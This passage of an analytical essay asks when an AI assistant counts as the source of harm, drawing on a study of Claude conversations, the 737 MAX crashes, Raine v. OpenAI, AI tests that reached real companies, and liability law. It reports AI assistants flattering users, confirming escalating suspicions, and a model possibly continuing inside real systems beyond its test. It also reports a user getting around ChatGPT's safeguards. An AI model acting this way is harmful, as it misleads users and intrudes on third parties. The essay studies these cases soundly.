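The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions they appeared to regret in 0.018 per cent. Some people in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say that it wasn't really them. These rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

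Users usually asked for what Claude gave them. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or what exactly to write back, and they seldom objected to the answers. This fits the defender's view that the wish starts with the principal. But when the risk was to users' beliefs, most conversations escalated. A user would describe a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would return with a larger one. By the tenth message, Claude's previous nine replies may have shaped much of what the user was asking for.

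Sharma and colleagues observed conversations without varying the AI, so they can't separate Claude's effect on what users asked for from the effect of whatever troubled the users beforehand. They also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which excludes most attempts to harm other people on purpose. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI's design changes either the instruction or its execution, though it does identify where a change might occur.

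Sharma and colleagues also found a possible reason why such behaviour could persist. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Developers have commonly used human approval to train assistants, so they could be rewarding answers that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply even though it was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

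### Which influence threatens the source version

We would not expect an AI that was trying to do what its principal wanted to flatter her, give her false confirmation or advise her to lie, if what she wants includes a reasonably accurate view of her own situation. OpenAI already counts some influence on users as misalignment. A defender can therefore treat these effects as failures of alignment or competence, and the source version makes no promise about such failures. The same applies to variant (c) if the assistant proposed the deletion in a misleading way.

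This answer has a drawback, because some users plainly want flattery and go back to the AI that provides it. To call such an AI misaligned, the defender has to appeal to what users would want on reflection. The defender then has to apply that standard in every case, even when it would be more convenient to say that the users got what they asked for.

Even a perfectly honest AI would have other effects on what people ask for. An obedient machine lets people do wrong without the discomfort of doing it themselves or the risk that an employee will refuse. With its help, some harmful plans that used to take a week's work take little effort. It also gives people power they have never had to learn to use, as Dai feared. These effects don't come from defects in the AI's aims or abilities, and greater competence would strengthen most of them. If influence is a problem for the source version, it is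 because of these effects.

The defender can reply that every tool and adviser affects what people choose. A credit card makes shoppers more willing to spend, and some people sue their neighbours only because they have found a good lawyer. We still say that the shopper ran up the debt and the client brought the case. In the die game, some participants stayed honest even when they could cheat just by setting a scale, so the machine didn't force anyone to cheat.

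This seems right for individual users. A person who asked for maximum profit, knowing what it meant, can't excuse this by saying the scale made it easy. But if a developer knows that one interface leads about 25 users in 100 to cheat and another leads about 85, and chooses the second because customers like it, the developer seems responsible for some of the difference. The AI itself may be blameless. The claim that it is not the source of harm could then be true and still mislead people into thinking that the user caused everything the AI didn't.

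The comparison with human advisers is also weaker when the AI can carry out the plans it suggests. A lawyer who encourages a lawsuit has to persuade the client, then a court. An AI assistant can suggest a plan, answer the principal's doubts and carry it out within a minute, and the same model may be doing this for millions of people. Even so, none of the experiments shows that an honest, competent AI assistant leads its principals to order more harm than they would order from a human assistant.

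### An experiment to settle it

To find out, researchers would have to vary the AI at random while keeping the principals alike. Suppose they recruit several thousand people to run a small simulated business with a partner, who is a real participant and loses real money if things go badly. Each person has a chance to gain by shifting costs onto the partner. The researchers assign people at random to do the work in one of these ways:

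- by hand
- through a human assistant
- through an AI that takes explicit orders
- through the same AI, but with only a general goal to set
- through the same AI, which first states in a sentence what the order will do to the partner

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so differences in what they ask for would come from the arrangement, not the people. Everyone using an assistant would write instructions in ordinary language, which avoids comparing a written rule with a point on a scale. The researchers would record each instruction before anyone acted on it, so refusals couldn't affect the count. Judges who didn't know which group an instruction came from would decide whether it was harmful. The AI would have to pass a test of alignment and competence beforehand.

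The quantity of interest is the difference in q between two groups. If 25 per cent of people give a harmful instruction to a human assistant and 30 per cent give one to the AI, the number of people each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

This would be a large study, but smaller in total than the one by Köbis and colleagues.

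If people asked the AI for no more harm than they asked of a human assistant, the defender could fairly say that AI adds nothing to the ordinary effects of delegation. If they asked for more, but the extra requests disappeared when the AI stated the consequences, developers could prevent the increase by having the AI state them, and a demanding standard of competence might require this. The result would be worst for the source version if the increase persisted with every version of the AI, since some harmful orders would then exist only because an aligned, competent AI was there to receive them. The researchers could tell how many such orders there were, but not who gave them.

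Researchers can't give participants the sudden, enormous power that Dai had in mind in a laboratory, or follow their values for ten years in an hour-long study. They could at least ask participants again some months later whether they stood by what they had ordered.

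## Who was held responsible in actual cases

Researchers can decide what would count against an AI before an experiment begins. After a real disaster, people assign responsibility already knowing what happened, and they often include those who may have to pay for the damage. A company that denies its AI was the source of the harm may be applying a rule it would have accepted before the disaster, or it may have looked for a rule that clears the company.

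One way to judge responsibility is to ask, in each of several very different cases, who intended the harm, who knew about it, who could have prevented it, and whom each party blamed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both planes were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

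Boeing had added MCAS to make the plane handle more like the previous model, which had smaller engines. MCAS therefore looks like an aligned system that killed people. So far as such software can try to do anything, it was trying to do what its designers wanted, but it was wrong about the plane's angle. Christiano's apple buyer makes the same kind of mistake. MCAS isn't usually called AI, but Boeing could have used a neural network for the same job, so the argument doesn't depend on the label.

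The argument is right that nobody had to intend harm. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very weak oversight by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and interviews with the people in charge.

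Boeing had set a standard for MCAS's competence before the crashes. By March 2016, its internal requirements for MCAS included having no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and not interfering with recovery from a dive. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress in 2019 that MCAS had put the plane into a dive from which the crews couldn't recover. In Hubinger's terms, MCAS lacked capability robustness, because it did its job only while the sensor worked. Someone who claims that alignment and competence together are enough can therefore call MCAS incompetent without inventing a standard after the fact. The crashes are not a counterexample to that claim.

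The plane had two sensors of the kind that failed, but Boeing let MCAS act on the reading from one. Even if MCAS handled the data it received correctly, relying on one sensor was Boeing's decision, whether or not we count the sensor as part of the system.

It is unclear whether MCAS was aligned, because that depends on who its principal was. If it was Boeing, MCAS served its principal but acted on a wrong assessment of the situation, whereas if it was the pilots, MCAS worked against its principal. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to raise it.

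Many people could have prevented the Lion Air crash, and they knew very different things:

| Party | What they knew before the crash | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | A test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator found the result "catastrophic" | Make MCAS compare both sensors, and tell regulators about the test |
| The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS | By his own account, not that it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced that test result | Find out before approving it |
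| The FAA | Not the test result, as far as the committee could establish | Examine MCAS more closely, and keep it in the pilots' manual |
| The repair firm and the airline's mechanics | That the sensor was a refurbished part | Find its calibration error by testing it |
| The crew of the plane's previous flight | That switching off power to the stabiliser had stopped the nose-down movements | Record this in the maintenance log |

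In 2012, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS should meet a stricter safety standard, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise a malfunction quickly enough. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated in six internal documents that a slow reaction could be catastrophic. The committee found no sign that anyone at Boeing told the FAA.

Boeing had a rule beforehand that pilots were supposed to deal with a malfunction, and it expected them to do so typically within about four seconds. But several aviation authorities, in a review, couldn't tell what the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times was based on. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the two fatal flights with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely, and found that none of the crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

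Most MAX pilots had not heard of MCAS. Boeing asked the FAA in March 2016 for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, hours after managers approved a redesign that let it activate in a wider range of conditions. The FAA eventually agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about the redesign. Even a rule made in advance is unfair if the people blamed under it don't know what they have to do.

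After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing blamed a supplier for an alert that should have told crews when the two sensors disagreed but didn't work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had tested the supplier's software in 2015 without noticing the problem, discovered it in 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. The president of a union representing American Airlines pilots blamed Boeing for hiding MCAS from pilots. The chief project engineer answered that Boeing had followed the process for certifying aircraft as safe. Boeing later acknowledged "the mistakes we have made", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

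According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. They treated Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the factors included the plane's design and poor pilot training. According to extracts published by World of Aviation, the investigators identified contributing factors by asking what difference eliminating them would have made, which resembles the but-for test.

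So the fault lay partly in the system's lack of competence, not in anyone's wish to do harm. But much of it lay with people who had relevant information and didn't pass it on. Neither "alignment" nor "competence" describes that failure if we apply those words only to the software.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. In August 2025 his family sued OpenAI, arguing that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had drawn him towards taking his own life. They are suing in state court in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, Carrier Management (2025) reported. The family also accuse OpenAI of releasing the model he used, GPT-4o, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

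OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing later that year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately got around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of support more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get past these warnings.

The filing used "misuse" more loosely than writers on AI safety usually do. Futurism quoted OpenAI's argument that the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by Adam's misuse, or his unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable or improper use. A child who lies about his age to get help with homework, for example, uses a product in an unauthorised way but means no harm. The words "in whole or in part" also meant that OpenAI didn't need to show that Adam was the only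 cause, and they left room for a court to find that he was one of several.

The family don't have to show that OpenAI intended harm, because neither negligence nor product liability requires it. The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI could have known, what ChatGPT could have detected, and what each could have done. The warnings support both sides. They suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly tried to direct Adam to help, which favors OpenAI, but also that it repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder to call his use unforeseeable. OpenAI can answer that detecting a worrying message is different from knowing what someone intends, especially if he has given a false explanation. A court would have to look closely at the conversations to decide between these accounts.

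After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and alerts for parents when it determines that a teenager may be in distress. This shows that the company could build such measures, but whether it was at fault for not building them earlier depends on what it knew at the time.

In variant (a), a warning followed by an informed order was enough to excuse Mara's assistant. That reasoning doesn't apply to this case, because an agent's duty to inform and then obey assumes a principal who is able to make the decision. Even after repeated referrals to support, a child in distress is not in the same position as an adult making an informed decision about her own files.

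OpenAI relied on its terms of use, so it can point to a rule that existed before the harm. But the company wrote that rule itself, and it has also published a definition of misalignment that covers an AI influencing people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. If the family's account is accurate, the same events would count as misalignment under that definition and as misuse under OpenAI's defence. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, because defence lawyers usually make every available argument, whether or not it reflects their client's general view. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

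These reports describe what each side argued in 2025, not what a court found. OpenAI has since faced many more lawsuits, including two over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Soelberg killed her and then himself, and the lawsuits, brought separately on behalf of their estates, allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed Soelberg's estate's lawsuit to continue alongside hers. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, and he didn't decide either question. Her estate's lawsuit raises a problem for any defence based on the user's conduct, because blaming Soelberg for his own death doesn't make his mother responsible for hers, much as Mara's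 consent in (a) doesn't cover her partner's loss in (d).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, October 2026) describes eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The complaints allege that OpenAI was at fault, but they do not establish whether it was.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. Some of the AI companies attributed this to misconfiguration, meaning someone had set up the test wrongly.

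A wrong setting can explain an incident without settling whether the model behaved well. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice computer, but a wrong setting connects it to a real company's computer instead. If the model has no way to tell the two apart, it is doing what its principal wants given the information it has, and the fault is in the set-up. If it finds customers' records, recognises them as real and carries on, the set-up is still at fault, but so is the model, because a faithful assistant should have stopped and asked.

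"Misconfiguration" therefore means that whoever controlled the test's connections could have prevented the intrusion, but it doesn't establish what the model knew. To find that out, investigators would need a record of what the model saw and did after it reached the real system. The developer could also have written down before the test how the model should behave if it encountered a real system. Without such a standard, a developer may be tempted to blame the configuration, because correcting a setting takes less work than retraining a model.

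In Raine, OpenAI's argument moves responsibility from the company to a user. But when a developer tests its own model, the developer is the principal, so saying that the model only did what its principal asked leaves responsibility with the company. It might then be true that the model was not the source of the harm, but that would be little comfort to the companies whose systems it entered, which hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

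### What the law lets each party say

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill that created this rule, AB 316, became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as narrow and says that some AI developers had attempted this defence.

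AB 316 bars developers from arguing that the AI, and not they, caused the harm. A defender of the source version argues almost the opposite, that the AI didn't cause the harm because its principal did. The law still allows this second argument, because defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or organisation. OpenAI makes this kind of argument about Adam Raine when it blames the user and not the AI.

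Amendments made in September 2025, late in the bill's passage, made these exceptions clearer. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature also sets out an older rule. Under it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except so far as the injured person brought the injury on themselves, so a court can divide the responsibility.

The European Union has also changed its law with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, its ability to keep learning after release, and the particular needs of its intended users. The injured person must prove the defect,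 the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

That proof could be very hard to provide for a complicated AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that the defect or link exists. It is then up to the manufacturer to prove otherwise.

The Directive also allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if a defect and the injured person's own fault together cause the damage, but somebody else's part in causing it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

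Suppose Mara uses the assistant at home, and it deletes family records she shares with her brother, costing each of them 20,000 euros. A court finds that the software was defective and that Mara's order was careless. If the court thinks Mara was 40 per cent at fault and reduces her award in proportion, she receives 12,000 euros. Her brother can still claim the full 20,000 from the manufacturer, because Mara is a third party to his claim and her carelessness doesn't reduce it. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of that money from Mara under national law.

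This is close to the distinction between variants (a) and (d), but the Directive applies it only when the product is defective. If the assistant did everything its users were entitled to expect, its manufacturer would owe the brother nothing under these rules, no matter how careless Mara had been.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so a clause saying that users accept all the risks would not protect it. Terms of use that banned a dangerous activity might still help it argue that the user was at fault, or that nobody could reasonably have expected that use. If a company improves its safeguards after a tragedy, the safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

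The new rules will apply to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on 9 December covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the mistake. The old rules will continue to apply to earlier products, so an AI model already on sale in October 2026 doesn't come under the new rules merely because someone uses it in 2027.

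### Shared liability and a yes-or-no claim

Courts can divide liability, whereas the source version concerns only whether the AI was the source of the harm. In a hypothetical case, a court awards a million euros and holds the AI's developer responsible for 60 per cent, the business that deployed it for 15 per cent and the user for 25 per cent. The AI has no share. These are shares of a fixed total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

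The verdict wouldn't show whether the source version was true in that case, because the developer might owe the same 60 per cent for different reasons. It might have sold an AI that deceived the user, in which case the AI was plausibly the source of the harm. Or it might have given a perfectly faithful AI to customers it knew to be dangerous, in which case the customers would be the source under the source version.

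An injured person can sometimes receive compensation before the law settles each business's share of the responsibility. Under the Directive, if several businesses are liable for the same damage, a court can hold them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of them. The businesses can argue afterwards about who should have paid. A company that pays the full amount therefore hasn't necessarily done most of the harm.

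A legal ruling doesn't settle the moral question either. The law may make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took every reasonable care, on the grounds that the business should bear the cost rather than the person who was hurt. A company can also behave badly while following the rules. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with regulations, and the House committee concluded from this that the regulations were inadequate, not that nobody was at fault for the crashes.

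A law's limits can also exclude a real wrong. The Directive generally gives people 10 years after a product's release to start a claim, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear, but a company that was at fault is still at fault after the period ends. The Directive also covers lost data only if they were not used for professional purposes. Mara's accounts belonged to her business, so she would get nothing under the Directive for losing them, even in variant (b), where her assistant knew what it was about to delete and didn't tell her. She would have to rely on her contract or on other national laws, and the result might depend on the country she lived in.
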